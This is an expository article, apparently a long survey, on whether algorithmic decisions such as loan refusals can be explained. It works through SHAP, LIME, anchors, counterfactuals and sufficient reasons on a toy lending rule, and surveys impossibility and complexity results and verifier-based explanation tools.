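# Can algorithmic decisions be explained in practice? Impossibility results, practical failures and the right to explanation

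## What counts as explaining an algorithmic decision?

An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person or case that a computer program makes, or influences by producing a score. Banks use such programs to grant or refuse loans, employers use them to choose applicants to interview, and public agencies use them to assess benefit claims. Explaining such a decision means telling someone why it came out as it did, and the research field that builds tools for this is called explainable AI. Early programs were easier to explain. MYCIN, a 1970s research system that diagnosed bloodstream infections, could list the hand-written rules behind a diagnosis. Many programs that score people today learn from past cases instead, and what they learn may be millions of interacting numbers that no one wrote by hand or can read as rules.

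Legislatures and courts have established a right to explanation, a legal entitlement to an account of an automated or AI-assisted decision about oneself. Meanwhile, computer scientists have proved that explanations cannot have certain combinations of desirable properties. Whether these proofs are an obstacle to the legal right depends largely on what an explanation is, and researchers have not agreed on that. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, call the field "pre-paradigmatic" for this reason. They propose that an explanation of a model is a summary of a complicated function, much as an average is a summary of a dataset, and that someone still has to show that each kind of summary answers a question people actually have.

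A decision function is the rule, written or learned from data, that turns facts about a case into a decision or score. A local explanation is an account of one decision, while a global explanation is an account of the whole decision function. A global explanation is often a surrogate, which Páez describes in *Axe the X in XAI* as a readable model with approximately the same outputs as the original. A common choice is a small decision tree, which is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions.

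Explanations also differ in where they come from. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run after the model is trained. An inherently interpretable model needs no such procedure because it is designed so that people can read its decision rule directly.

An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the decision function does. In its report on four principles for explainable AI, the US standards agency (NIST, 2021) distinguishes faithfulness from the requirement that the recipient can understand the explanation. Faithfulness alone is easy to achieve. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the example of an "explanation" that only repeats the output, which is perfectly faithful but useless. A letter telling an applicant that the bank refused the loan because the application failed the bank's criteria comes close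 to this.

### One refusal, three explanations

Suppose a lender approves an application if income is sufficient (A) and either debt is low (B) or employment is long (C). Each condition is 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not. One applicant has low debt but too little income and a short employment record, so A=0, B=1, C=0, and the lender refuses. Anyone can read this rule, so it is an inherently interpretable model. It is a useful example because readers can check every explanation against it.

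A sufficient reason is a set of facts about the case that fixes the decision whatever the other facts are. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, add that the set must be minimal, meaning that no fact can be removed without losing that guarantee. Their example is a college-admission rule of nearly the same form, which requires applicants to pass the entrance exam and also to be repeat applicants, have high grades or have work experience. The definition also applies to some learned classifiers, including some neural networks, because researchers can convert them into logical formulas with identical outputs. For the refused borrower, the only sufficient reason is A=0. If income is insufficient, the lender refuses under all four combinations of debt and employment, but the borrower's actual debt and employment don't guarantee a refusal, either alone or together.

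A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts, ideally the smallest one, that would have produced a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a bank refused a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have offered it at £45,000. For the borrower here, the change is A=1 (sufficient income), because the lender would then approve the loan with everything else as it was.

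The remaining explanation is numerical. A feature score is a number saying how much one input fact contributed to an output; the literature calls it feature attribution. SHAP, the widely used method that Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, computes feature scores with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Each member receives the average of what they add on joining, taken over every order in which the team could assemble. In SHAP the members are the facts and the winnings are the model's output:

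φᵢ = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the score of fact i, n is the number of facts, and the sum runs over every set S of the other facts, where s is the size of S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the facts in which exactly the facts in S come before i. The term v(S) is the average output when the facts in S keep the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do in the population.

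Computing v requires a population. In this example, each fact is 0 or 1 with equal chance, independently of the others. An approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0.

| Facts held at the applicant's values | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 3/8 |
| Debt (B=1) | 1/2 |
| Employment (C=0) | 1/4 |
| Debt and employment | 1/2 |
| Any set that includes income (A=0) | 0 |

Three facts can be added in six orders. Income comes first in two of them and lowers the average from 3/8 to 0. It lowers the average by 1/2 in the one order where it follows debt alone, by 1/4 in the one where it follows employment alone, and by 1/2 in the two where it comes last. The mean of these six changes is −5/12. Debt raises the average by 1/8 in the two orders where it comes first, by 1/4 in the one where it follows employment alone, and by nothing once income has been added, so its mean change is +1/12. Employment lowers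 the average by 1/8 in the two orders where it comes first and otherwise changes nothing, so its mean change is −1/24.

The scores add up to −3/8, which is the output (0) minus its average (3/8). Lundberg and Lee require scores to add up in this way. They also require that a fact absent from the input scores zero, and that a fact's score does not fall if the model changes so that the fact's contribution grows or stays the same. Among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only the Shapley formula satisfies all three conditions.

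Income matters most, as in the other two explanations. The −1/24 for employment is harder to interpret. Because this applicant's debt is low, the length of their employment cannot affect the outcome at any income, so the score reflects how employment affects the outcome for other people. (SHAP can even give a score to a fact that is irrelevant to the decision in a strict logical sense.) The scores also depend on the population. If nine in ten applicants had sufficient income, the score for income would be −3/4 instead of −5/12, even though the rule and the applicant would be the same.

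### Approximations, rules and slopes

Real models rarely come as a line of logic, so other tools probe them from outside. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presented one such tool, LIME. It generates altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model to the results, typically a weighted sum of a few facts. Copies closer to the original have more influence on the fit. The weights in the sum are the explanation, and they depend on how wide a neighborhood one chooses. For the refused borrower, a sum fitted only to the case itself and the three cases that differ from it in one fact puts a weight of 1 on income and 0 on everything else. Fitted equally to all eight possible cases, it puts 3/4 on income and 1/4 each on debt and employment. Ribeiro and colleagues require only that the explanation agree with the model near the case, which they call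 local faithfulness, and they warn that facts that matter globally may not matter locally, and vice versa.

Users of such a weighted sum cannot tell how far it applies, so the same researchers later proposed anchors, if-then rules whose conditions state which cases they cover. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) measures each rule by its precision, the share of cases meeting its condition that get the same output as the original case, and its coverage, the share of all cases that meet the condition. It requires a precision of at least 95 percent. On data from the lending website Lending Club, one anchor was that if a borrower's FICO score (an American credit rating) is 649 or less, the model predicts a bad loan. For the refused borrower, "if income is insufficient, refuse" has precision 1 and covers half of all cases. "If employment is short, refuse" has precision 3/4, which is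 below the required level. An anchor with precision 1 is very close to a sufficient reason, and Darwiche and Hirth treat anchors as approximations to sufficient reasons.

A gradient measures how fast a model's output changes with a small change in each input. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) defines an explanation as the gradient of the probability that the model assigns to a class. For a lender, the gradient with respect to income would be the change in the estimated chance of repayment per extra pound of income. The method needs a smooth score. A decision tree's output changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

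Bordt and colleagues sort these explanation tools by whether anyone can state the question that each one answers. Counterfactuals show what would need to change to get a different prediction, and anchors also have a clear meaning within the region they cover. Feature scores are supposed to show which facts were important, but the many scoring methods give very different results for the same decision, so they cannot all be measuring the same thing.

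### What people want explanations for

Wachter and colleagues named three things an explanation should help the affected person do: understand the decision, contest it, and learn what to change for next time. Developers want to find faults in a model, and outside bodies want to audit it. An explanation can serve one of these purposes well and another badly.

Understanding can be tested fairly directly. In their work on anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues ask how often people are right when they feel confident about what a model will do with a new case. The refused borrower who learns that A=0 is a sufficient reason can correctly predict a refusal for everyone with insufficient income, and should make no prediction about anyone else.

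Recourse is what a person can change to get a different decision in future, and a true, well-understood reason may not show them what that is. Consider a second applicant, who fails all three conditions. Insufficient income is again enough for a refusal, and so is high debt combined with short employment. If the lender reports only the income, the applicant may spend a year raising it and be refused again. A counterfactual would have prevented this by showing that the smallest change that leads to approval involves both income and either debt or employment.

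*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026), drawing on earlier work by Karimi and colleagues, explains that counterfactuals often treat facts as if each could change alone. A third applicant has long employment, high debt and too little income. Sufficient income would get the loan approved if nothing else changed, but the obvious way to earn more is to take a new job, which would end the long employment and lead the lender to refuse again. Other counterfactuals are true but impossible to act on, such as being three years younger.

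Contestability is a person's ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it reversed, whereas recourse presumes that the decision was correct. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish the two by what a rejected loan applicant claims about repayment. An applicant seeking recourse accepts the lender's judgment that they would not repay, and tries to change both that fact and the decision. Someone contesting the decision maintains that they would have repaid, so only the decision has to change. Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards: wrong data about the applicant, further facts that the lender left out, and the existence of equally good models that give different predictions for the applicant. In their analysis, counterfactuals, LIME and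 anchors can at most show that the model errs somewhere near the applicant's case.

Huang and Grote require less, only information that shows a serious possibility of error and so justifies a review. They still find that one counterfactual cannot be expected to both provide this and give useful advice. In their example, Kenji, a rejected job applicant, would have been hired if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. The year of experience is the smaller change and the useful advice, but an employer who reports only that leaves out his ground for complaint. The conflict is systematic, because the facts that an employer may not use tend to be facts that people cannot change. Testing the forbidden facts one at a time is also not enough. A model might reject a woman of color who would still have been rejected as a white woman or as a man of color, but would have been accepted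 as a white man. With k yes-or-no facts, there are 2ᵏ − 1 combinations to try, which is three for two facts and 1,023 for ten.

Wachter and colleagues foresaw part of the difficulty and recommended giving people several counterfactuals. This helps less if the employer chooses them, because an employer facing a complaint has a motive to choose harmless ones. A counterfactual can sometimes serve both purposes. If the lender has recorded the wrong income, for example, the counterfactual A=1 shows the applicant which entry needs correcting.

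Developers looking for faults can work with less accurate explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy on messages held back from training. The explanation of a single message showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism group. A developer who finds one such fault has reason to re-examine the data, even if LIME's explanations of the next ten messages are wrong. A person challenging a single decision needs the explanation of that decision to be accurate.

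An outside auditor asks about the system as a whole. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of AI in the public sector, separates the acceptability of an individual decision from the justifiability of deploying the system. It finds that explanations can prompt challenges at either level, but the two kinds of challenge need different information. Suppose an auditor suspects that the lender's preference for long employment shuts out young people. Neither the sufficient reason nor the counterfactual for the refused borrower mentions employment, although both are correct. The auditor needs a global explanation, or simply approval rates by age. Conversely, as Huang and Grote point out, a model that treats groups alike on average may still have discriminated against one person.

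### How to read an impossibility result

An impossibility result is a proof that no method can meet a stated set of conditions for every case in a stated class. How much it matters in practice depends on the conditions and cases chosen, starting with the models it covers.

An explanation conveys information by shrinking the model class, which is the set of decision functions that the recipient must still consider possible. With three yes-or-no facts, there are 256 possible lending rules. Knowing that the loan was refused leaves 128. The counterfactual reduces that number to 64, and the sufficient reason reduces it to 15. The SHAP scores leave only the true rule, provided that the recipient knows the population behind the averages and is willing to work backwards from the scores. In this toy example, the SHAP scores are the hardest explanation to read and carry the most information.

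How much a gradient reveals about a model depends on the class of functions the model is known to belong to. Günther and colleagues consider a recipient who knows that the model's score is a straight-line function of the facts. The gradient at one point, together with the score there, then determines the entire function. If the function can also depart from a straight line by smooth wiggles, however tiny, the gradient at the applicant's point could belong to a wiggle. For any finite set of other cases, the gradient then rules out no pattern of outputs that the applicant's score alone had left possible. A theorem about this larger class does not apply to a lender who can show that its function is a straight line.

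Results also differ in the property they require of an explanation. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it can rule out some pattern of outputs on a random sample of further cases. If it only had to rule out at least one function, even the useless gradient of a decision tree would qualify, because a slope of zero shows that the tree has no threshold exactly at the applicant's values. A reader can accept a proof and still dismiss its conclusion if the required property seems unreasonably strong, but not if the property is as modest as learning something beyond the decision itself.

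An impossibility result can also concern either the worst case or the typical one. A proof that no method succeeds on every case needs only one failure, possibly on a program that nobody would write, so it rules out a guarantee without showing how often explanations fail for actual borrowers. The negative results of Günther and colleagues are stronger in this respect because they hold for every function in the class and almost every applicant, given an honest provider who computes each explanation exactly. But the recipient counts as learning something only if they can exclude a pattern of outputs with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations together could at least make some patterns improbable.

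## Can a computer program explain the decisions of any other program?

The best-known impossibility results in computer science are older than machine learning and apply to programs in general. The first is about whether a program ever finishes, which any full account of the program should include.

Joosten and Montoya García (2024), in *Le Nozze di Giustizia*, an introduction to mathematical logic for lawyers, compare three small programs that each start from a whole number. The first subtracts 1 until it reaches 0 and stops. The second adds 1 forever. The third repeatedly halves the number if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and stops when it reaches 1. Starting from 3, it goes through 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 to 1. When they wrote, the third program had stopped for every number anyone had tried, but nobody had proved that it always would.

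In the 1930s, the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop. Determining this is known as the halting problem. If such a program, H, existed, a programmer could use it to write another program, D. Given the text of any program X, D would use H to determine whether X stops when it receives its own text as input. D would then run forever if X stops, and stop if X runs forever. If D received its own text, it would therefore stop exactly when it runs forever, which is impossible, so D cannot exist. Since D needs only a few lines of code beyond H, H cannot exist either.

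Joosten and Montoya García imagine a tax office that wants to be sure its software always produces an answer. The office may well be able to prove this for its own software, but no single checker can work for all software.

In 1953, H. G. Rice extended Turing's result to any property of a program's input-output behavior that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem shows that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

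No program can determine, for every lending program, whether it ever uses ethnicity, in the sense that changing only the recorded ethnicity would change the answer for at least one applicant. If such a checker existed, we could take any program P and any input x and apply the checker to a new lending program that first runs P on x, ignores the result, and then approves one ethnic group and refuses everyone else. If P stops on x, the new program discriminates. If P runs forever, the new program never answers any applicant, so it treats them all the same. The checker's result would therefore show whether P stops on x, and Turing proved that no program can determine this in every case. The general proof has the same form, but replaces the discriminating step with any program that has the property in question or, if a program that never answers already counts as having the property, with one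 that lacks it.

### Is advanced AI unexplainable?

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has tried to extend such limits to explanation itself. His first claim, unexplainability, is that for certain decisions of an intelligent system, no explanation can be both 100 percent accurate and comprehensible. His second, incomprehensibility, is that for certain decisions, no human can completely understand any explanation that is 100 percent accurate.

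His example is a neural network that takes a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant as input. Listing every fact and weight would help nobody, and he argues that naming only the top two facts would be inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed. But if two facts form a sufficient reason for the decision, the other 98 cannot change the outcome, whatever they added to the score, and an explanation that names only those two is exact. Some decisions have no short sufficient reason, but his example doesn't show that the mortgage decision is one of them. Other theorems address how short a faithful explanation can be.

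Yampolskiy also argues from data compression. One can encode any decision, together with its data and model, as a string of bits. There are 2ᴺ strings of N bits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. This is a theorem, but the argument also treats an explanation as a compressed copy of the data and model, which is an informal step. An explanation does not need to contain enough information to rebuild the lender's software. "Income is insufficient" is a faithful explanation even though it leaves out nearly everything about the lending rule.

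Another argument uses Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Yampolskiy pairs AI decisions with mathematical conjectures and explanations with proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. He adds that the pairing need not preserve the meaning of the decision, but if it doesn't, a conjecture's lack of a proof implies nothing about the decision paired with it. A more literal translation leads to the opposite conclusion, because "Given this application, this program outputs a refusal" is a statement about a finite calculation. If the statement is true, writing out the calculation step by step proves it.

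Yampolskiy sometimes uses "explanation" to mean a proof that the decision was right. For example, a chess program can justify sacrificing its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves. A lending decision can't be proved right in this way, because whether an applicant would have repaid is not a mathematical question.

His case for incomprehensibility rests on comparisons, such as the roughly seven items that people can hold in short-term memory and the fact that nobody has scored above 250 on an IQ test. These comparisons suggest that nobody could understand some explanations, but they don't prove it. He is also mainly concerned with superintelligent systems that act in unrestricted domains, and he accepts that narrow programs, such as one that plays tic-tac-toe, are explainable. A lending model also has a narrow task, although it may be much larger than a tic-tac-toe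 program.

A later survey, *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), is more cautious. It sorts impossibility results into five categories by cause. Deduction covers limits on what anyone can prove or compute, including the theorems of Turing, Rice and Gödel. Indistinguishability covers cases where different inner workings would produce the same observations. Induction covers cases where many models fit a limited body of experience, tradeoffs cover goals that nobody can fully achieve together, and intractability covers problems that are solvable in principle but require too much computation in practice. Brcic and Yampolskiy place unexplainability and incomprehensibility under deduction and mark both as not proven. They note that both depend on treating an explanation as a proof, and that the original paper does not specify what accuracy is measured against.

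Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey adds its own argument that the only perfectly correct explanation of a decision is its execution trace, the record of every step the program took from input to output, or something equivalent. Any simpler account is one of several that fit the decision, so whoever gives the explanation can choose a flattering one. They describe their proof as a sketch. "Perfectly correct" has to mean "complete" here, because a sufficient reason leaves out most of the trace without containing anything false. Their point about choice still holds, because a decision can have several sufficient reasons.

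Legal scholars have also drawn strong conclusions from the halting problem. In *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Calderonio (2023) infers from it that nobody can predict whether a specific program will stop, and argues from this that AI merely executes commands, so responsibility always lies with a human. A footnote in the same article quotes the lawyer Lorin Brennan, who correctly says that people can predict that some specific programs will halt, but not whether every program will halt in every case. The halting problem is not a reason to hold humans responsible, though there may be other good reasons to do so.

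### Why a lending model is different

A lending model in use is one fixed program, usually a very simple one. A decision tree with ten levels checks at most ten conditions. A standard neural network does the same number of multiplications and additions for every applicant. Both always stop, and even a language model stops if its operator limits the length of its answers. If the application form also has a finite number of possible answers, the question about ethnicity becomes decidable, because an auditor can run the model on every possible application and compare the results for those that differ only in ethnicity.

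The lender can also store the execution trace of each decision. For a decision tree, the trace is a short list of questions and answers that the applicant could read. For a neural network, it may be a list of millions of multiplications. Both traces are complete records of what happened, but each covers only one application. To find out whether the decision would have been the same with a longer employment record, the lender has to run the program again with that change.

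The obstacle is now computing time. With 3 yes/no facts there are 8 possible applications. With 30 there are about 1.07 billion, which a computer that checks a billion per second can get through in about one second. With 300 there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which would take the same computer 2 × 10⁸¹ seconds. Joosten and Montoya García point out that the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Faster hardware barely helps, because a computer that is twice as fast can handle only one more fact in the same time.

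Some questions don't require so many runs. To find out whether ethnicity alone made the difference for one borrower, the auditor changes that entry and runs the model again. The number of runs grows rapidly only when the question is about all applicants, or about everything that the borrower's other facts could have been. Even then, trying every case may be unnecessary. The lender in the earlier example requires sufficient income and either low debt or long employment, so an auditor who knows this rule can tell without eight runs that everyone with insufficient income is refused. How much computation a method can avoid by using a model's structure depends on the type of model.

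### What makes a question hard

Complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. Below, "fast" means running in polynomial time. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast method can solve.

NP is the class of problems where a yes answer is easy to confirm once someone supplies a solution. "Can this refusal be reversed by changing at most five facts?" is in NP because one run of the model can confirm that the right changes work, although finding them may take a long search. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield fast methods for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP.

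The class coNP contains questions whose "no" answers are easy to confirm. For example, the answer to "Do these five facts guarantee a refusal?" is no if a single applicant with the same five facts is approved. A higher class, Σ₂ᵖ, combines the two difficulties. "Do any five of the borrower's facts guarantee the refusal?" requires a search for the five facts, and even once they are found, they must be checked against every combination of values for the other facts. #P contains counting problems, such as how many possible applicants with insufficient income the model would approve.

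*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses these classes to compare three types of model with yes/no inputs: decision diagrams, perceptrons and neural networks. The decision diagrams, which include decision trees, are flow charts that never test the same fact twice on one path. A perceptron adds up points for each fact and approves if the total reaches a threshold. The neural networks have layers of units that each compute a weighted sum and replace negative results with zero.

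| Question about a decision | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k facts reverse it? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k facts? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this set of facts a sufficient reason? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| With these facts fixed, how many cases would the model approve? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

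The lender's rule is a perceptron, so it shows why that column is mostly easy. The rule gives two points for sufficient income and one each for low debt and long employment, and it approves anyone with at least three points. The refused borrower has one point, for low debt. An algorithm can find the smallest change by ranking the possible improvements by the points they add and making the most valuable first. Sufficient income would bring the total to three, so one change is enough. To find the smallest sufficient reason, the algorithm can rank the facts by how strongly they favor refusal. Insufficient income comes first and is enough by itself, because the other two facts can supply at most two points.

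No such shortcut works for neural networks in general, because they can compute any logical formula. With inputs of 0 and 1, a unit that replaces negative results with zero acts as NOT if it computes 1 − x, and as AND if it adds up n inputs and subtracts n − 1. Someone could therefore build a network that approves an application only if the answers solve a large logic puzzle. Checking whether this network refuses everybody would mean checking whether the puzzle has no solution.

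The problem in the second row of the table is NP-complete even for decision trees, but only because it concerns the smallest reason. Darwiche and Hirth only require a reason to be minimal, not to be the smallest. For the applicant who failed all three of the lender's conditions, high debt together with short employment is a minimal reason, although insufficient income alone is a smaller one. A minimal reason is easy to find in a tree by starting with all the facts and removing them one at a time, putting a fact back if the rest no longer guarantee the decision. With 300 facts this takes 300 checks, each of which is fast, as the third row shows.

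Most of this advantage disappears when lenders combine many trees, as they often do. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) proves that several explanation problems are NP-hard for neural networks with binary weights, and for random forests and boosted trees, which combine the outputs of many trees by voting or addition. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) studies how hard it is to determine whether a given fact, such as ethnicity, appears in at least one minimal sufficient reason for a decision. The problem is in P for a single tree. For forests, boosted trees and neural networks, the paper proves only that it is no harder than Σ₂ᵖ.

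Another approach is to translate the model into a logical circuit with a convenient structure. Darwiche and Hirth show that a single formula capturing all the sufficient reasons for a decision can then be computed in time proportional to the size of the circuit, even if there are exponentially many reasons. The formula can also be used to test for bias, because changing ethnicity alone can change a decision only if every sufficient reason for that decision includes ethnicity. However, the circuit can be far larger than the original model.

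All the claims that no fast method exists depend on P and NP being different. Most computer scientists believe they are, but Joosten and Montoya García still described this as a conjecture in 2024. If P and NP were equal, every entry in the first three rows of the table would become fast in theory, although exact counting might stay hard. The claim that smallest sufficient reasons are harder to find for networks than for trees also depends on Σ₂ᵖ containing problems outside NP. The halting problem, Rice's theorem and the count of 2 × 10⁹⁰ applications depend on neither assumption.

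The table also describes worst cases, so it doesn't show that a particular bank's network is hard to explain. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest looking for features of a model that determine how hard it is to explain in practice. They offer depth as one candidate. Under a further assumption, they prove that for networks whose weights have few digits, the smallest change is harder to find with 36 layers than with 6.

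### Reasons that hold most of the time

A sufficient reason has to hold in every case, including combinations of facts that almost never occur. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) studies a weaker guarantee, in which a set of facts must keep the decision the same with probability at least δ when the other facts vary at random. For the refused borrower, short employment alone meets this guarantee at δ = 3/4, the precision of the corresponding rule in the earlier example.

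Finding a small set of this kind is harder. For any δ of at least 1/2 and below 1, the problem is complete for the class NPᴾᴾ, which combines a search over possible sets with an exact comparison of probabilities for each set. In practice, the probabilities can be estimated by sampling. A thousand random cases are enough to estimate a share of 95 percent to within about 1.4 percentage points, whether there are 30 facts or 300. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore also consider a version of the problem that ignores sets that fall just short of δ, for which sampling is accurate enough.

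The search remains hard. A list of all d facts is at most d times longer than the shortest possible list. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee a much better result, meaning a list within a factor of d^(1−α) of the shortest for any α above 0.

The problem again becomes easier if the list doesn't have to be the shortest. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) proves that, for decision trees and several other restricted types of model, a fast method can find sets from which no single fact can be removed without the probability falling below δ. An applicant would rarely mind receiving four facts when three would have been enough. The difference would matter more if the method returned forty, and removing facts one by one does not rule this out.

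### When exact SHAP scores are affordable

The SHAP scores in the earlier example required averages over every subset of three facts. With 300 facts, there are as many subsets as there are possible applications, so the formula is impractical without a shortcut. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) shows that if the facts in the population are independent of each other, computing SHAP scores is as hard as computing the model's average output, so a shortcut exists exactly when that average can be computed efficiently.

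Anyone who has the scores and the output can work out the average output, because the scores add up to the output minus that average. Conversely, anyone who can compute the average can recover the scores by computing it repeatedly with slightly different probabilities for the facts, then solving a system of linear equations. The number of averages needed grows only in proportion to the number of facts.

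This makes exact scores easy to compute for decision trees. Each path through a tree has a probability, and the average output is the sum over all paths of that probability times the output at the end. The lender's rule has two paths that end in approval. Sufficient income with low debt has probability 1/4, and sufficient income with high debt and long employment has probability 1/8, which add up to the 3/8 in the earlier table. Exact scores are also practical to compute for linear regression, and for forests and boosted trees whose output is the sum or average of the trees' outputs. If the lender converts that sum into a yes or no, the argument no longer applies.

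Computing the scores is #P-hard even for logistic regression, one of the simplest and most widely used models. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the facts and then converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. This conversion is nonlinear, which makes the scores hard to compute. A lender can avoid the problem by explaining the weighted sum instead. The score of each fact is then its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. These scores are exact, but they are not in units of probability.

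Real facts are rarely independent. People with long employment, for example, tend to earn more. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that even mild dependence makes the problem NP-hard, including for a model that just outputs one of its inputs. Using the lender's actual records as the population makes the problem #P-hard, although computing the average output then takes only one pass through the records. Their proof also covers the problem that TreeSHAP, a popular fast program for tree models, was designed to solve. They give an example where the published TreeSHAP algorithm returns wrong scores. Their result implies that, under the usual assumptions, no correction could make it both exact and fast in general.

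*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) shows that even approximating SHAP scores can be hard. It considers rules that approve anyone who meets at least one of several packages of conditions. Even if each package contains at most two conditions and the facts are independent, no fast method can approximate every SHAP score to within a small percentage of its value. When packages can be any size, no fast method can always determine which of two facts has the higher score. Both results assume that random choices do not make NP-hard problems easy. The lender's rule has this form, since it approves applicants with sufficient income and low debt, or with sufficient income and long employment. If such a rule had hundreds of packages, its SHAP scores could be infeasible to approximate, even though the rule would still be readable and the smallest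 change that would get a refused applicant approved would still be easy to find by looking for the package with the fewest missing conditions.

These results are about relative error. Random sampling still keeps the absolute error small, because each sampled order of the facts gives a contribution between −1 and 1. With 10,000 samples, the standard error of a score is at most 0.01. That is accurate enough for the refused borrower's income score of −5/12, but the employment score of −1/24 could easily be off by a quarter of its value, and a ranking of many small scores would be unreliable.

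Arenas and colleagues also give a fast algorithm for computing exact scores when the facts are independent. It works for a broad class of logical circuits that includes decision trees. Leopoldo Bertossi, a co-author, and another colleague later used the algorithm on binary neural networks after converting them into such circuits.

### Exact explanations of neural networks in practice

Hardness results allow for easy cases, so researchers have built tools that look for exact explanations and give up when time runs out. Most of them use a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a neural network's output stays the same for a range of inputs. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which removes facts one by one and uses the verifier for each check. The guarantee is often weaker than the one in the original definition, because the verifier lets the other inputs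 vary only within a chosen distance of their actual values, rather than take any value. This makes sense for the brightness of a pixel, but for a yes/no fact in a loan application, the distance has to be large enough to include the opposite answer.

The networks in these experiments are small. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) tested how running time grows, using images of handwritten digits from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels and networks with two hidden layers of 50 units each, which gives about 8,000 to 128,000 weights. The researchers chose a small design because larger ones too often hit the time limit. As they added layers, running time grew moderately for an existing tool called VeriX and faster for their own method. A lending network with 300 facts and the same two hidden layers would have about 17,500 weights, which is within this range, although a test on images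 does not show how well a verifier would work on loan data.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports speed-ups of up to ten times on small networks. On larger image networks, the verifier often cannot settle whether an input matters, so the paper redefines an explanation to account for what the verifier could not prove. This fits a general prediction by Joosten and Montoya García that when a program gets stuck because of computational limits, engineers will notice and find another approach, if necessary by ignoring the original specification. The new explanations are still rigorous, but they depend on the strength of the verifier as well as on the model.

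Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, calculate bounds to reduce the number of computationally demanding checks. In the lender's points system, for example, if income is insufficient and the other two facts can be anything, the total is between 0 and 2, which is below 3, so a single calculation excludes both other facts from the explanation. In a neural network the bounds become looser with each layer, and a fact may stay in the explanation only because the bounds were too loose to exclude it. Boumazouza and colleagues therefore also estimate how far their explanations are from minimal ones. They describe FAME as the first method that scales to large neural networks (large by the standards of this line of research) while reducing the size of explanations. They also report that it is faster than VeriX+, a successor to VeriX, and gives shorter explanations on medium-sized and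 large networks.

Lenders can also choose a model that is easier to verify. A neural additive model gives each fact its own small network and adds up the results, so the verifier can examine each network separately. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) shows that the number of verifier queries grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. For 300 facts, the base-2 logarithm is about 8, whereas removing facts one by one takes 300 checks. According to the same paper, verification is still too slow for the best current models, so a lender that relies on a large language model cannot yet get explanations with this kind of guarantee. Finding the parts of such a model that produce a given output is a separate, computationally hard problem.

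## Can an explanation be both short and completely faithful?

Faster computers would remove some of the obstacles to explanation, but a complete account of a model could still be too long for anyone to read. Kolmogorov complexity measures how long such an account has to be. It is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces a given object. A text that repeats "01" a million times has low complexity, because one line of code can print it. A record of two million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. The choice of programming language changes the result by at most a constant, because an interpreter of fixed size lets a program written in one language run in another. The complexity of a decision function is the length of the shortest program that makes the same decisions as the function in every possible case.

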